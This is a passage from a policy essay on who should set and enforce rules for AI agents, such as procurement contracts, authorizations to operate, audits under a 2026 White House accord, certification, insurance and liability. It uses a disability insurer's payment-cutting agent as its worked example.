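Asking vendors about the agent itself might fix this. GovRAMP published a form in July on which vendors describe an AI product's data use, controls, risks and limitations, but experience with an older form, the AI FactSheet, is discouraging. More than 300 public bodies in the United States use the FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed sheets and interviews with 19 people who write or read them. Governments wanted the sheets for assessing risk, while vendors often treated them as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. The answers often lacked the detail on design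 and testing that buyers needed, and the coalition behind the FactSheet mainly checked whether vendors had filled it in.

Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the forms can still be useful for starting a conversation in which a buyer learns more, provided that testing or an outside evaluation follows. The insurer could reasonably use a form to decide which vendors to meet, but not to decide whether an agent may cut payments.

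The federal rules cover more than security. OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI require testing on realistic cases, monitoring and appeals, which do concern wrong payments. The argument for applying the federal rules outside government works if the private rule combines those practices with the form of an authorization to operate (ATO), which covers one use and has one signature, an end date and conditions. Copying only the security certifications would defeat the argument, and it is the more likely mistake because they come with ready-made checklists and an industry that sells them. Even the combined approach has little track record, since several agencies missed the April 2026 deadline for applying OMB's practices.

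### Who should write the rules

Scholars of procurement disagree about whether buying is a legitimate way to make rules for AI at all.

Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese take an optimistic view in *Procurement as AI Governance* (2021), which describes contract standards as a kind of "soft law" that could spread good practices through the industry. Their essay for The Regulatory Review, *The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (2022), gives the example of a Texas school district that relied partly on scores from a private company's algorithm to decide which teachers to dismiss. The company refused to reveal its method, and a federal court let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. If the district had bargained for a limited waiver of trade secrecy before it signed the contract, the teachers could have tested their scores. Agencies can also fit contract terms to each use and revise them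 as the technology changes.

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, think that better contracts would not solve the main problem. They start with Wisconsin's use of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. When a defendant challenged its use up to the state's supreme court, no court could establish how the program took gender into account. The state had apparently left that choice to the vendor. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that such choices are policy, but that procurement law treats them as ordinary purchases. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase, and the public has no say. They want agencies to apply the standards of administrative law instead, with expert deliberation, public participation and reasons that a court can review. They also call for "contestable" designs, which show users the value judgments built into a system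 and let people change them over time.

Tillipman accepts that procurement is powerful but objects that it can bypass legislative debate and formal review. The government is often the first to interpret a contract, and the vendor's remedy is usually money, months or years later. Tillipman's example is the agreement that OpenAI reached with the Pentagon in February 2026. Within days, after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees, OpenAI's chief executive used a social media post to announce new wording on domestic surveillance. The new wording may have been better, but it was adopted without legislative debate or formal review.

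The June article adds that procurement is "weak at constraining what the government does with these tools" but very effective at making suppliers comply. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Tillipman proposes that NIST, the civilian standards institute, publish a common method and accredit outside assessors to apply it, with the classified details in an annex. In *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026), Tillipman agrees that GSA's proposed clause addresses real gaps, such as weak testing rights, but objects that it puts too much policy into one contract term.

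The evidence on existing contracts favors the skeptics. A study of state AI contracts, which the Law and Technology Workshop announced for December 2025, found that they often fail to address the particular risks of algorithms. It called procurement "a blunt regulatory instrument" and attributed these gaps to limited bargaining power, lack of information and generic templates. The Federation of American Scientists puts the median value of more than 600 state AI contracts at about $1 million, too little to persuade a large developer to change its product. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, also considers regulation by contract ineffective and proposes an independent authority. Ben Dor and Coglianese wrote about what contracts could contain, so this evidence doesn't refute them, but it suggests that most agencies won't write such contracts on their own.

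The dispute is sharper outside government. Mulligan and Bamberger can ask an agency to hear the public because administrative law already applies to it, but that law doesn't apply to the insurer. If the insurer wrote its own test and signed its own approval, claimants would have even less say than the defendant in Wisconsin. Extending these rules to companies is therefore acceptable only if a public body writes the standard in the open and the company applies it. For insurance, the obvious choices are state legislatures and the state regulators who already supervise how insurers handle claims.

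### Outside auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now promised:

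- by December 31, 2026, to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls
- by January 31, 2027, to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance

An auditor with proper access could examine how a developer tests its models and whether it delays a release when the results are bad. No authorizing official has this view inside the developer. The official at the benefits agency sees only one product and whatever the vendor sends with it. A single audit of the developer would be relevant to every customer, including the insurer.

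But the companies choose their auditors, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who reports years later. FedRAMP's experience with vendor-paid assessors is another reason for caution. Even an excellent audit of OpenAI would not reveal that a disability insurer had connected a good model to an unreliable source of payroll data.

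### Certification, insurance and liability

A private certifier could examine the insurer's own setup. Certification gives many customers and courts evidence they can use without waiting for a government office. Its value depends on what the certifier tests. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organization manages AI, so a certificate doesn't establish that a particular agent makes few mistakes. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests the US system for clearing medical devices as a model for large buyers. In that system, a manufacturer usually shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That test would suit agents badly, because a new model can resemble the old one on most tasks and still fail on unusual incomes.

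Liability insurance puts a price on the risk, whereas an authorizing official can only approve, refuse or attach conditions, and loses no money if the agent fails. An underwriter could charge the disability insurer far more for an agent that changes payments than for one that drafts proposals, which would give the company a reason to choose the safer design every year. But the underwriter needs loss data, and data about last year's model may not fit this year's. One faulty update could also cause losses at hundreds of clients on the same day, a kind of risk underwriters dislike. And because the policy pays only when someone makes a claim against the company, the underwriter would lose no money when the agent wrongly cuts payments and nobody notices.

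Unlike an ATO, a lawsuit can compensate an injured person and have a judge who doesn't work for the company decide the case. Liability also lets the company choose its own precautions, so nobody has to approve an agent in advance and a careful company isn't delayed by a checklist.

Liability does too little to deter the 20 wrong cuts. Suppose five of the 20 claimants contest them and win. If the company only has to repay what it owed those five, it pays $42,000 for the year and keeps $126,000. To make the errors unprofitable, it would have to pay them four times their losses. Many states do allow extra damages when an insurer unreasonably refuses to pay. But much disability insurance comes through employers, and under the federal law on employer plans, claimants can generally recover only the benefit itself and sometimes their lawyers' fees. For these policies, liability alone is too weak,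 and checking each cut before it takes effect works better than the threat of a later lawsuit.

These arrangements work better together than separately. A log and a signed error rate would make a lawsuit easier to win, and an underwriter would ask for the test results if lawsuits were a realistic prospect.

### An authorization for the disability agent

A state regulator could require an authorization of a few pages for the disability agent. It might contain the following.

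| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Use | compare reported earnings with payroll data on existing claims and propose reductions; no judging whether someone is still disabled |
| Access | its own account, one claim at a time; it can enter a reduction only after an examiner releases it |
| Test | 600 past cases that the vendor has never seen, with no wrongful reduction |
| Check before a cut | an examiner confirms the earnings with the claimant or the employer |
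| Fail-safe | the agent stops if proposed reductions double in a week |
| New model | no proposals until it passes the same test |
| Notice and appeal | the claimant receives the evidence and can appeal to someone who didn't make the decision |
| Log | kept until the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed |
| Term | six months, with a named officer who can suspend the agent at any time |

If the agent passes the test, the company can be 95% confident that the agent makes a wrongful reduction in fewer than 0.5% of similar cases. That still allows almost 100 mistakes in 20,000 claims, so the examiner's check has to stay. The check would take little work, since at 1,000 reductions a year, examiners would confirm about four per working day.

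Several people could refuse to approve this agent, but their reasons differ a lot. The head of claims knows the work best but has the least reason to refuse, because the agent saves money. The security chief might refuse if the payroll service handled data carelessly, but wouldn't normally ask whether the reductions were correct. The general counsel has a better reason to refuse, because a signed error rate could end up in front of a jury. But that risk might just as easily lead the lawyers to advise against measuring the error rate, so the test has to be compulsory.

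Outsiders have some power too. An employer that buys the policy for its staff could refuse to renew if sick employees complained, and an underwriter could exclude the agent from the company's liability coverage. The state regulator has the strongest public reason to refuse an agent, but it couldn't read a file for every agent at every insurer. It could instead inspect a sample of the logs and require companies to submit their test results.

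The claimant has the most to lose but has no part in the sign-off. A public agency is at least ultimately accountable to voters, including the people who receive its payments. At an insurer, the closest substitute would be to give the power of refusal to an officer whose pay doesn't depend on claims savings, and to require the company to explain itself to the regulator if it dismisses the officer for using that power.
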